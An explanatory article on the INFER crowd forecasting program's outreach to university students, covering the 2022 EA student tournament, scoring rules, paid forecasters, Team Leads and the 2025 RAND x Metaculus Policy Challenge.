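# INFER's university forecasting program and student competitions

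## What was INFER, and why did it recruit students?

INFER, short for INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk, was an American crowd forecasting program. It collected probability estimates from many people on the same question and combined them into one forecast for US government policymakers. The questions were mostly about technology and geopolitics, and the forecasters were volunteers from the public and a smaller paid group.

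The program also looked for forecasters in universities. Its "university program" was several separate efforts over about five years. The largest documented ones are a 2022 tournament between student groups in the effective altruism (EA) movement, which seeks to do the most good through evidence and reasoning, and the RAND x Metaculus Policy Challenge, a prize contest for university students that opened in October 2025. Smaller efforts used paid recruiters and university courses.

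### From Foretell to RAND

The program changed its name and host organization twice. It began as Foretell, a pilot at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first season started on 24 February 2020, according to the season dates on the later RAND Forecasting Initiative site, and CSET published an introduction that June.

CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes a method for breaking big questions into small ones. An expert proposes a scenario for the world three to seven years ahead, such as a new Cold War between the United States and China. The expert then lists signposts on the way there, such as rising tension between the two countries. For each signpost, CSET looked for something anyone could check within three to 18 months, for example the value of US-China trade by the end of 2020. Forecasters worked only on these checkable items. The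 reasoning was that a policymaker can do little with a bare prediction of a Cold War but can track a trade figure.

Foretell became part of INFER on 31 January 2022. Russell (2022) announced the change in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* and put the number of forecasters up to then at more than 2,000. Russell was chief scientist of the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a Defense Department-funded laboratory at the University of Maryland. ARLIS ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company that built the forecasting site. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, provided the seed money. Policymakers would now define the questions. In practice, INFER's staff worked between policymakers and forecasters, breaking strategic questions with horizons of ten years or more into shorter-term ones, much as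 CSET had done.

RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government, took over the program in February 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) dates the relaunch as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) to that September, when RAND's own staff began to forecast alongside the public. As late as May 2025, RAND (2025) wrote that RFI aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions.

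The program had closed by August 2026. On its site, now a read-only archive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) states that it "has concluded" but gives no date or reason, and no other public announcement of either is known. Dictus (2025), in *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight*, was still presenting the method on RFI's behalf on 16 December 2025. RFI counts seven seasons in the archive, and the first five cover 2020 to 2024. If the last two also followed the calendar, the seventh was 2026, and the program stopped partway through it.

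According to the archive, 3,433 forecasters submitted 200,901 forecasts over those seven seasons and wrote 183,752 rationales, or short explanations of their forecasts. The program published 409 questions and scored 298 of them.

### What forecasters did, and who read the results

A typical question from 2022 asked whether the United States would have the world's fastest supercomputer in June of that year. A forecaster entered a probability between 0 and 100% and a rationale, then updated both as news arrived. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) asked people to do this several times a month and expect to spend several minutes a week on the site. Only the last forecast of a day counted. Forecasters needed no particular background.

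The site then combined the individual forecasts into a crowd forecast. At first this was their mean, though INFER planned to give more weight to people with better records. When the answer became known, the staff "resolved" the question, usually using a source named in advance, and the site scored everyone who had forecast on it.

INFER produced quarterly reports for government readers that gave the probabilities, how they had changed and the forecasters' reasons. It also sent alerts when the crowd's forecast changed sharply. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022) lists alerts on protests in Russia, semiconductor plants in Europe, the Brothers of Italy party's election results and Chinese chip production. According to the same post, officials found the context around the forecasts at least as valuable as the numbers. This is plausible, since an analyst who sees a forecast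 of 30% will want to know the reasons for it, especially if the analyst's own office estimates 70%.

Because forecasters' rationales went into reports for government, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) later restricted the use of chatbots. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) allowed forecasters to use them for research, with attribution, but warned that people who repeatedly posted machine-written rationales could be removed.

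Under RAND, research teams also became customers. One team asked for forecasts on Russian disinformation ahead of Germany's 2025 elections. Another, studying China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools, compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. The organisers are the only source for all of this, and they don't name any decision that a forecast changed. Their accounts show that officials and researchers received the forecasts, but not that the forecasts had the direct impact on policy that the program promised.

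### How the site kept score

The site measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) explains that Cultivate Labs adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Scores on a yes-or-no question therefore range from 0, for someone certain and right, to 2, for someone certain and wrong. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

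A raw Brier score is a poor measure of skill, since some questions are much easier than others. The leaderboards therefore used the relative Brier score (earlier called "Net Brier Points"), which is a forecaster's score minus the crowd's on the same question. Suppose a student says 80%, the crowd says 60%, and the event happens. The student was off by 0.2 on both "yes" and "no", so the student's score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The crowd was off by 0.4 on both, so its score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The student's relative score is 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24, which is negative because the student did better than the crowd.

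If the event had not happened, the student would have scored 1.28 against the crowd's 0.72, a difference of +0.56. Departing from the crowd's forecast therefore improves the student's relative score by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.56 if it doesn't. In this case, it improves the score on average only if the true chance is above 70%.

In practice, the site calculated the difference for each day and divided the total by the number of days the question was open, so a student who joined halfway through would get −0.12 rather than −0.24. It is somewhat unclear what "the crowd" means here. Schuler and colleagues' formula uses the median of the individual forecasters' scores on each day, while Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, define it as the score of the combined forecast. The second benchmark is probably harder to beat, because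 individual errors partly cancel in an averaged forecast, which can never score worse than the average of the individual scores.

A season's score was a sum, not an average. Sempere and Lawsen say so for Foretell, INFER called the accuracy score "cumulative" in its 2022 guidance, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) described each resolved question as moving a cumulative score up or down. The published scores therefore depend on how many questions someone forecast as well as how accurate they were. If our student repeated that −0.24 on ten questions, they would finish on −2.4, ahead of a more accurate forecaster who scored −0.5 on each of three. Someone who took part only from April to July had fewer chances to build a good total than someone who forecast all year. A single miss could also outweigh the rest of a forecaster's results. One member's scores on the RFI site include three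 questions from 2025 that each moved the total by less than 0.13, and a fourth, on whether the United States would strike Iran before August, that added 1.646.

The scoring rule on Cultivate Labs's sites was also flawed. Sempere and Lawsen proved that it was not "proper", meaning that forecasters did not always get their best expected score by reporting what they believed. Suppose a question runs for a year, and there is a 10% chance that the event happens in the first two weeks, which would close the question at once. Otherwise, the event will not happen at all. The forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score if the question closes early, but only 2/52 of it if the question runs the full year. A forecaster who knows this gets the best expected score by starting at 74% instead of the honest 10%.

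The distortion affects only questions that can close early, and Sempere and Lawsen doubted that forecasters were exploiting it on purpose. But "will X happen by this date?" is about the most common kind of question. The Iran question was of this kind and closed in June, well before its deadline.

### The paid forecasters

Most people on the site forecast without pay, apart from occasional rewards. The exceptions were the Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom the program selected mostly on past performance and paid to forecast every month. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* lists the 2025 pay as $200 a month for eight to ten hours' work, or $20 to $25 an hour. Pros had to forecast at least every two weeks and preferably every week, write thoughtful rationales, and focus on questions that needed more forecasts. Those who met these requirements stayed for the season and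 might be invited to the next.

In *2023 Pro Forecaster selections begin in December* (2022), INFER offered up to 100 Pro Forecaster places to returning Pros, forecasters who had earned a "Pro Starter Award" during the year, and outsiders who applied through an open call for people with a strong record on another forecasting site or expertise in a relevant subject. Graduate students could qualify on expertise alone. In *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative told such applicants that they needed no forecasting experience. There were 86 Pros in 2022, 85 in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

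These few dozen people did most of the forecasting. INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023) credits them with 21,225 forecasts in the 2022 season, "the bulk" of the site's activity. According to INFER's review of the year, written shortly before the season ended, Pros had made nearly 20,000 of somewhat more than 33,000 forecasts, or about 60%. The site then had some 900 active forecasters, so Pros had made about 230 forecasts each on average, and everyone else about 16.

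Relying so heavily on a few people is awkward for a crowd forecasting program. Dictus told government audiences that one reason to ask a crowd is that many perspectives soften the effect of any one person's biases. The 60% figure probably overstates the Pros' influence on the crowd forecast, since it counts every update and Pros updated often. But a site that gets most of its forecasts from 86 people would struggle if thirty of them lost interest.

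The wider crowd also seems to have shrunk. The season rankings on one member's profile included 450 forecasters in 2022, 375 in 2023 and 167 in 2024. The rule for getting into the ranking may have changed, so the drop doesn't prove that people left. The number of forecasts hardly fell, however, and RFI counted 32,565 in 2024.

### Why students?

The organisers' reasons for recruiting students had largely to do with fit. Tolchard (2022), in *Effective altruism students hone forecasting skills in first INFER tournament*, wrote that the philosophy of effective altruism matched INFER's purpose and made its college students "a natural fit as forecasters". People in the movement already regarded forecasting as an important skill, because directing money or effort to where it will do the most good requires predicting what will happen. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's EA group gave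 the example of working out where the next famine will be.

The other reason was that students could practise on live questions, watch their accuracy over time, and contribute to something the US government would read. Josephson liked that the program gave novices room to improve. Hannah Erlebach of EA Cambridge, the other group that helped organise the tournament, thought the main appeal of forecasting was how accessible it is, and hoped to encourage a culture of forecasting in university groups.

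INFER's *Team Leads cross the finish line on half-year forecasting tournament with teammates* (2023) names attracting new forecasters as a primary goal of at least one later contest. The contest was for Team Leads, whom INFER paid a small stipend to recruit and run a team, often from among colleagues, students and friends.

Nobody at INFER argued that students would be more accurate than its existing forecasters, and there was no particular reason to expect it. Many entrants in the 2022 tournament had never forecast before, according to *EA Tournament participants learned to forecast for a better future* (Tolchard, October 2022). INFER invited five of the entrants to become Pros.

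## How did the 2022 tournament for student groups work?

The tournament these novices entered ran from 1 April to 31 July 2022. Henry Tolchard organised it at INFER, and Erlebach in Cambridge and Josephson in Chicago coordinated it among the student groups. Any university EA group could enter.

The 2022 tournament was INFER's first, but not the first between EA student groups. *EA Uni Group Forecasting Tournament* (2020) announced that the Chicago group would hold one that October, with more than ten schools already signed up. A student from one of the most active groups in an earlier contest recalled that the group had mostly had four active members, fewer than the five INFER wanted in 2022.

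### Teams, scores and prizes

Each team needed at least five people with some tie to an EA university group, though they didn't all have to be students. To win a prize, a team also needed at least five active forecasters in every month of the contest. The official rules, INFER's *EA College Forecasting Tournament* (2022), don't define "active". When a student worried about finding five people, the organisers said small groups could enter jointly with another university and split any prize, or recruit friends from outside the group.

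Team members forecast individually, and INFER combined their results into a team score. The team with the lowest relative Brier score won. Only certain questions counted, so INFER calculated the standings separately from the site's ordinary team leaderboard, which covered every scored question.

The organisers told entrants that INFER would aggregate their forecasts but gave no formula, and the formula could affect a team's score. Suppose one teammate says 60%, another says 100%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0, which average 0.16. Their average forecast is 80%, which scores only 0.08. A team could therefore benefit from disagreement among its members if INFER scored their average forecast, but not if it averaged their scores.

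The size of the prize fund depended on how many people were active each month across all the teams. The fund was $2,500 for 50 active forecasters, $5,000 for 100, and $10,000 for 200 or more, so each team benefited when its rivals stayed active. INFER paid out $2,500, so the contest probably had at least 50 active forecasters every month but fewer than 100 in at least one month. INFER's example split for a fund of that size was $1,000, $800 and $700. The money went to the university group or a cause of its choice, not to the students. Individuals could also compete for the site's ordinary rewards, then worth about $12,000 in total.

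### Who entered, and how much they forecast

The entrants included groups from Stanford, Columbia, Yale, Cambridge, St Andrews, Edinburgh, Delhi and Aalto University in Finland. Reported totals vary. Tolchard counted 100 recruits from 13 universities on 20 April, with ten days left to sign up, and eleven groups and nearly 100 participants in October. In December, INFER wrote of "more than 11" universities.

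INFER didn't explain why these figures differ, but they can all be right. The April count covered people who had signed up, and some of them may never have forecast. Two groups may have dropped out, perhaps because they couldn't find five active members. Or some universities may have entered jointly, which would also explain how more than eleven universities could form only eleven groups.

Over four months, the participants made more than 1,100 forecasts and wrote more than 1,600 comments on 16 questions. That is only about 11 forecasts per person, fewer than the number of questions, so many students must have skipped some questions, and few can have updated their forecasts often. The students supplied about 3% of the forecasts on the site that year. The comment count may include the rationales that the site requested with each forecast, in which case only about 500 comments were something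 else, such as replies to teammates.

The University of Delhi's group came first, Aalto's second and St Andrews's third. Edinburgh received an honourable mention for its activity throughout the contest.

### What the questions asked

The 16 questions covered microelectronics, the technology industry, cryptocurrencies and AI policy. They were ordinary questions on INFER's public site, so students forecast alongside everyone else. The organisers had planned to release them fairly evenly over the four months and mostly chose questions that would resolve before the contest ended.

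The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022?* (2021) opened in July 2021, long before the students arrived. Japan's Fugaku was the fastest at the time. The answer depended mainly on whether the Frontier machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory would be ready, and whether China would enter one of its new machines in the official rankings. The United States took first place. The crowd's final forecast was only 58%, so a forecaster could still have beaten it by a wide margin.

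A shorter question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the end of day closing price* (2022), opened on 7 April and asked about a fund that holds shares in 25 large semiconductor companies. Forecasters divided their probability among five price bands for 6 May. The fund closed in the lowest band, below $240, which the crowd's final forecast had given a 66% chance. Knowing about chips probably helped little. Forecasters could have got most of what they needed from the current price and how far it usually moved in the number of days left.

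In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce vote* (2022), forecasters predicted whether the subcommittee would vote on the Algorithmic Accountability Act by the end of July. The bill would have made companies assess the effects of their automated systems. A casual reader could easily mistake this for a question about whether the bill was popular or would become law. No vote took place, and the crowd's final forecast gave that outcome a 99% probability.

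The fourth example, on whether France would fine the facial recognition company Clearview AI, similarly depended on timing. It is also the one example where a student explained their approach.

### What training the students had

The training was informal. The organisers encouraged newcomers to practise on any open question before the contest and to work on their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often such events happen. In a typical calibration exercise, a person answers many factual questions, states their confidence in each answer, and then compares that confidence with how often they were right. Someone who is right on only 70% of the answers they gave 90% confidence learns to be less sure.

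The organisers recommended the tutorials on the forecasting site Metaculus and Calibrate Your Judgment, a web app with thousands of questions. According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, Open Philanthropy, INFER's funder, had developed the app to train its own staff. The reading list included the opening chapters of *Superforecasting*, a popular book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, and a summary of the research behind it. There was also a four-part video introduction. Tolchard promised events at which students could share tips and forecast together live. It is unknown how many students did the exercises or attended the events.

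INFER added some help during the contest. In May, its advice column, *Dear Fern* (2022), assured a reader with no background in technology that non-experts should forecast too. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog* lists introductions to microelectronics in June and to the global AI race in July. On 15 July, when the students had about two weeks left, INFER added a "pre-mortem" box to the forecasting form, in which people considered why they might be wrong.

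Most of INFER's own teaching material came too late for the students. It published its guide to making a first forecast on 26 October, nearly three months after the contest, although the organisers had linked to another article of first-forecast tips in the spring. INFER's *Sneak peek* (2022) announced a training program by the company Pytho in September, beginning with a live course on open-source research for selected Pros and casual forecasters. According to INFER's *Preview*, the full curriculum would have four levels, with the first module, on bias, due in October. Base rates, which are how often similar events have happened before, came only at the third level, although a student forecasting a regulator's decision in May would have needed them straight away.

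### Does short training work?

The recommended readings draw largely on the work of the Good Judgment Project, a research group that Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and others. It was one of five university-based teams that competed over four years in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The teams had to give daily probabilities on political and economic questions. The tournaments let the researchers train some forecasters and compare them with others who had no training.

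*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour. Trained forecasters consistently had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the control group's. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes two kinds of training that the project used. One taught probabilistic reasoning, including base rates, statistical models and common biases. The other taught people to develop scenarios by listing assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases. Each improved accuracy by around 10%.

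That is a good improvement for one hour, but it doesn't turn a novice into an expert. If a forecaster gives 55% to an answer that proves correct, their Brier score is about 0.40. Improving that score by 6 to 11% is equivalent to saying 57 or 58% instead. That difference is valuable over hundreds of questions, but luck could easily hide it in a contest of 16.

The results also don't transfer directly to INFER's students. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of one module on people who had been through it, whereas the students had a list of suggestions they could ignore. The experiments are good evidence that the organisers recommended the right kind of thing, but they don't show how much anyone in the tournament learned.

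The evidence on teamwork is encouraging but harder to interpret. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd, and credits four things: training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and better formulas for combining forecasts. Since the project used all four, its success alone can't show how much talking to each other helped. The elite teams are an especially poor guide to what a student club can expect, because their members were chosen for having already forecast well.

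### How the Delhi team worked

The winners attributed their success to close collaboration. They often met for group forecasting sessions, where they compared views on a question, gathered data and reached a rough consensus. Each member then submitted a separate forecast. Members also followed their favourite questions closely, so one person's work could inform the whole team.

Tolchard singles out the Algorithmic Accountability Act, on which Delhi had the best result of any team on any question. The crowd ended at 99% for the right answer, but the site compared forecasts on every day that a question was open. Delhi did well by being confident sooner, when the crowd must have been much less certain. Samuel Sadrach, a Delhi member, beat the crowd by 0.113, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Even if Sadrach's own forecasts were perfect, the crowd did as badly as someone who gave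 a vote about a 25% chance the whole time.

Sadrach's approach to the Clearview question is a good example of using a base rate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the French data protection authority (CNIL) announce a fine* (2022) opened on 26 May and asked whether CNIL would announce a fine before 31 July. There were good reasons to expect one. CNIL had ordered Clearview to delete its data on people in France, and its president had said in May that it was considering penalties. Italy's regulator had already fined the company €20 million in March (Willkie, 2022).

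All of this is mainly relevant to whether CNIL would fine Clearview at all, and much less to whether it would do so within nine weeks. So Sadrach used Google Translate to read older reports on companies that CNIL had fined, to find out how long the process usually took. Forecasters call this taking the "outside view", which means starting from similar past cases before considering what is special about the present one.

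The figures Sadrach found are not public, but an invented example can show the method. CNIL issued its order to Clearview on 26 November 2021, exactly six months before the question opened. Suppose a forecaster finds 20 earlier cases in which an order led to a fine. The fine came within six months in four cases, during the next two months in two, and later in 14. Clearview had already gone six months without a fine, so the forecaster excludes the first four cases. In two of the remaining 16, the fine came during the next two months, which gives an estimate of about 13%. If another four companies received an order but were never fined, the estimate falls to two in 20, or 10%.

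The forecaster can then adjust for details such as the president's remarks, which might justify going up to 15 or 20%. After that, the forecast should fall each week if nothing happens, because less time remains. This update is easy to forget because no news prompts it. The crowd eventually lowered its forecast and finished at 1%.

CNIL fined Clearview, but too late for the question. According to CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019* (2022), it appointed an investigating commissioner on 2 June, sent the commissioner's report to the company on 14 July, and held its hearing on 13 October. Hunton's *CNIL Fines Clearview AI 20 Million Euros* reports that the €20 million fine came on 17 October, which was 11 weeks after the question's deadline. A forecaster who had been sure in May that France would punish Clearview would still have scored terribly, because the fine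 missed the deadline.

### Did talking first cost the crowd some independence?

Averaging a crowd's forecasts helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If they agree on an answer beforehand, they may all make the same mistake. The Delhi team's method carried this risk, even though each member entered their own number at the end.

Averaging a group's forecasts reduces error much less when the members' errors are correlated. Suppose nine people, about the average size of a group in the tournament, each miss the ideal forecast by a similar amount. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The squared error of their average forecast is *r* + (1 − *r*)/9 times that of a single person. Averaging therefore removes almost 90% of the squared error if the errors are unrelated, but only 44% if the correlation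 is 0.5.

But students who read the same news and belong to the same movement will have correlated errors even before they talk. If discussion raises that correlation from 0.4 to 0.6, it still makes the group more accurate as long as it cuts each member's squared error by more than about 28%. That seems achievable for beginners, some of whom may not have known what a House subcommittee does. It would be much harder for experienced forecasters who have all done their research.

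The scores of two Delhi members suggest that the consensus carried over into their separate forecasts. Sadrach and a teammate who goes by shreya, whose results are also on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, both forecast on eleven questions that ended between 30 June and 1 August 2022. Their relative Brier scores differ by less than 0.01 on ten of them. Five of the eleven are below, with negative scores meaning better than the crowd.

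| Question | Sadrach | shreya |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subcommittee vote on the Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.113 | −0.112 |
| Self-driving car collisions in California, June 2022 | +0.087 | +0.081 |
| Intel's revenue, second quarter of 2022 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| Date for Mobileye's share offering | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| French fine on Clearview AI | −0.047 | −0.019 |

Some of this similarity means little, because on an easy question any two sensible people will end up close to the crowd and so to each other. The collisions question is better evidence that the members influenced each other. Both did clearly worse than the crowd there, by almost the same amount, as you would expect if team discussion had led them to the same mistake. Discussion probably also produced their larger, nearly identical gains on the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Their scores differ most on the Clearview question,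 which Sadrach had researched personally, so the members evidently didn't always copy the group's forecast.

The trade was probably good for Delhi, since the team had a lot to learn and won. INFER had more reason to worry, because it wanted a crowd forecast that drew on many separate judgments. Only 54 people forecast on the Algorithmic Accountability Act. If five of them were Delhi members who had agreed on an answer, 9% of the forecasters were giving a single shared opinion. Teams can reduce this problem by having each member write down a probability before the discussion and revise it afterwards, which preserves the original disagreements while still letting members learn from each other.

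## By what other routes did students join?

Some students were forecasting on the site before the 2022 tournament, and others joined later through routes that had little to do with effective altruism. Some of these routes were open to anyone, and the evidence that students used them is often only a sentence or two.

### Foretell's ambassadors

Foretell had volunteer "ambassadors" by the autumn of 2020, only two of whom are publicly named. *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020) introduces one of them, Molly Hickman, as a master's student in computer science at Virginia Tech. The other is Lennart Heim, later a researcher at RAND. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim recalled that Foretell had been looking for ambassadors and that the role involved meeting a group every two weeks to work on forecasts.

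Neither account ties the ambassador role to a campus. Hickman was a student but may not have recruited anyone at Virginia Tech, and it is unclear who was in Heim's group. The evidence shows only that ambassadors were volunteers and that at least one was a student, though Foretell may have hoped they would bring in their classmates.

Ambassadors did not need a forecasting record. Hickman, for example, had never made probability forecasts before joining Foretell. By contrast, most of the first 50 paid forecasters, announced in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (Pineda, 2021), were chosen for high scores on at least ten questions in the first season.

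By November 2020, Hickman was among the top 1 to 2% of more than 500 forecasters with accuracy scores. Pineda quotes four top forecasters, including Hickman and a doctoral student at a Chinese university who was also new to forecasting. So students could reach the top of the early rankings without a program designed for them. But Pineda chose these people for their scores, which were based on 20 questions at most, so their results don't show how well a typical student did.

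The same article describes a small group whose members worked more independently than the Delhi team did. Nuño Sempere, who then led the rankings, met two teammates every Sunday. They picked two questions each week and researched them separately before discussing them for about an hour. They usually arrived with different probabilities, which gave them something to debate. It is unknown whether the ambassadors' groups also worked this way.

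### Team Leads and the Future Bowl

INFER introduced its paid recruiters, the Team Leads, in autumn 2022. The ten leads were in six countries, including Mexico, Greece and the United States, and each had to keep ten team members active every month. They included undergraduates, graduate students, professors, engineers, marketing directors and government staff.

The teams were also open to non-students. Nicholas, a political risk analyst and Team Lead, advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for "longtermists and superforecasters", asking for as little as one forecast a month. Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future, and superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

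Some of the leads wanted a prize that only their teams could win, to help them recruit. INFER responded with the Future Bowl, a six-month contest that ended in April 2023. Its nine questions covered subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests and sanctions on Russia. The prize money totaled $5,000, of which $3,000 went to the winning team.

Members could discuss each question in a tab that only their team could see, and compare the team's combined forecast with the crowd's. INFER reported "hundreds of forecasts" in total. Ten full teams forecasting once per person on every question would have made 900, so most members probably skipped questions or rarely updated their forecasts.

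Mateo Rendon, a data scientist in Finland who had taken part in the 2022 student tournament, led the winning team. According to INFER, Rendon reused methods of collaboration from earlier experience, including a discussion group, meetups, joint forecasting sessions and regular reminders to keep going. Many of the team's members were new to forecasting. One of them, Sanyero, was also among the three people INFER recognised as the best individual forecasters. The student tournament therefore had an effect beyond its own entrants, because Rendon went on to recruit and teach other people.

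INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reports that the teams assembled by Team Leads made up 30% of active forecasters that year. That is about the share to expect if most leads met their targets, since ten leads with ten members each make 110 people, or 29% of the 375 in that season's ranking.

But the 30% doesn't show how many people were new recruits, or how many of those were students. First-time forecasters made up only about 17% of INFER's community in 2023. Some team members had probably joined when the teams formed in late 2022, and others may have been using the site for years.

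The size of the original stipend is unknown. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Want to build and lead a team of passionate forecasters?* later offered leads a flat $200 for every month in which at least ten newcomers each made one or more forecasts. A newcomer was anyone who had not forecast on the site in the past 12 months.

These terms gave leads a strong reason to recruit a tenth person, but no financial reason to encourage anyone to forecast more than once a month. The program paid a Pro the same $200 for eight to ten hours of forecasting, so paying it to a Team Lead made sense only if RFI particularly wanted new people or expected some of them to become regulars.

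The later advertisement also focused more on universities. It listed undergraduates and graduate students among its ideal candidates, along with professionals in relevant fields, and called for experience leading something, such as a campus group.

### University courses

The evidence that a university course used the platform is a single user profile on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site. In it, a first-year graduate student at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy mentioned taking "Forecasting and Policymaking", a course in Georgetown's master's program in foreign service.

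A student who mentions a course in a forecasting profile probably joined because of it. But the instructor may have required students to forecast, suggested it, or only discussed the site. No syllabus or instructor's name has been found. Foretell began at Georgetown, which makes a connection with the course more likely, but there is no evidence that CSET helped create it.

There is even less evidence that students joined through a class at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Heim was teaching AI governance there in 2024 and assigned "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters", a list of advice from Tetlock. In the same interview, he advised readers new to forecasting to read the list and then start forecasting on RFI, but there is no sign that his class had to forecast there.

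Other universities may have used the site in teaching, but no such course is known, so the number of students who joined through courses is also unknown.

### The Policy Challenge

The RAND x Metaculus Policy Challenge is much better documented. RAND sponsored the contest, and Metaculus ran it on its forecasting site from 1 October to 31 December 2025. Its 21 questions covered subjects such as North Korean nuclear testing, the risk of coups in Africa and Russia's economic growth.

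RFI staff recruited for the contest in person or by video. A notice from Middlebury lists a closed session on 24 September where Theiline Pigott and Marie Jones of RFI were to describe the contest to students. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, sponsored the session. No other campus session is known, though RFI may have held others.

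Anyone could forecast in the contest, but Metaculus (2025) limited cash prizes in its official rules to undergraduates, or their equivalent outside the United States, who were enrolled on 1 October 2025. Part-time and exchange students qualified. The registration page repeated the undergraduate limit (Metaculus, 2025).

The Middlebury notice mentioned no such limit, and RAND, announcing the winners, wrote only that comment prizes were for "registered university students", but the rules take precedence over both. The rules also made the Institute an odd place to recruit, because it mainly taught graduate students.

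The Middlebury notice also gave a different end date, 15 December. Metaculus last changed the rules on 30 September, after the session, so the organisers may have extended the contest. Although the registration page called the tournament "national", students abroad could enter and win.

Unlike the 2022 tournament, the contest was for individuals. Metaculus banned teams and bots, and asked students to register with a school email address so that it could check their eligibility. It advertised the contest as a way to learn forecasting, but the only exercise in the rules was an optional Forecasting Research Institute proficiency test that had no effect on the results.

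RFI would receive entrants' answers to the registration questions, linked to their public scores but without their names, and would not receive anyone's individual forecasts. With the winners' consent, Metaculus would then introduce them to RAND. For RFI, the contest was therefore mainly a way to find talent, whereas the 2022 students had forecast on INFER's own site and contributed to its crowd forecasts.

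### How the accuracy prizes worked

Of the original $10,000 purse, $7,000 was for accuracy and $3,000 for comments. Metaculus divided the accuracy money using its Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the calculation starts with the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between that figure and everyone else's. Positive scores are good, whereas on INFER's relative Brier score negative ones are.

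Suppose a student says 80% and everyone else says 60%. If the event happens, the student scores 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or +28.8. If it doesn't, the student scores 100 × (ln 0.2 − ln 0.4), or −69.3.

This method heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Metaculus accepted probabilities on yes-or-no questions only between 0.1% and 99.9%, because a forecast of 0% for something that then happened would score minus infinity. Even so, a student who said 99.9% throughout and was wrong, while everyone else said 60%, would score −599. That loss would cancel the gains from more than 20 successes like the one above, and the contest had 21 questions.

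Metaculus averaged each score over the whole time that a question was due to be open, counting zero for any time before a student's first forecast. It also counted zero for any time left when a question resolved early. This avoids the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found on Cultivate Labs's sites, because the first weeks of a question count for the same share of the score whether or not it resolves early.

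Metaculus added up each student's Peer scores, squared the total, and divided the prize money in proportion to these squares. Anyone with a negative total got nothing, and Metaculus redistributed prizes below $50 to people with higher scores.

Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which three forecasters with total scores of 1,200, 600 and 300 split a $1,000 prize pool, winning $762, $190 and $48. The second is as skilled as the first but joined halfway through, so they get half the score and a quarter of the first's prize. Squaring the scores strongly rewards people who start early and forecast on every question. Metaculus introduced the system in 2024 partly because one person had sometimes won more than 90% of the money under the old system.

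The system may still encourage some gambling. A student whose total was below zero in December would win nothing by staying cautious, so they could take big risks on the last few questions without losing anything. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper", meaning that honest forecasts are the best strategy. But this applies to tournaments with enough independent questions, and 21 may not be enough.

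First prize was $927 and fifth prize was $615. Because prizes were proportional to the square of the score, the winner scored only about 23% higher than the fifth-place student. RAND named only these five accuracy winners, who received $3,853 in total. If Metaculus paid out the full $7,000, at least six others must have won something, because none of them could have received more than $615.

### Why pay for comments?

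Sempere and Lawsen argued in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments discouraged people from sharing information. The Peer score has the same problem, because helping other forecasters lowers your own score. The student who said 80% when everyone else said 60% scored +28.8 when the event happened. If the student had posted a persuasive explanation at the start and the others had moved to 70%, the crowd would have been more accurate, but the student would have scored only +13.4.

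The comment prizes rewarded students for identifying "Key Factors", the things likely to drive an outcome, and explaining how these should affect the forecast. RFI's judges looked for clarity, substance and usefulness to decision-makers.

RAND announced these winners. A dash means that it announced no prize of that kind for the student.

| Username | Accuracy prize | Winning comments | Comment prize |
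|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bas_ | — | 13 | $1,600 |
| gabrielthomison | — | 6 | $1,200 |
| kenneth_c | $927 | 1 | $200 |
| kv_bhasin | $752 | 1 | $200 |
| BlakeDuvall | $785 | — | — |
| Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | $774 | — | — |
| cnilemc | $615 | — | — |
| bmazze99 | — | 2 | $400 |
| david.choldin | — | 1 | $200 |

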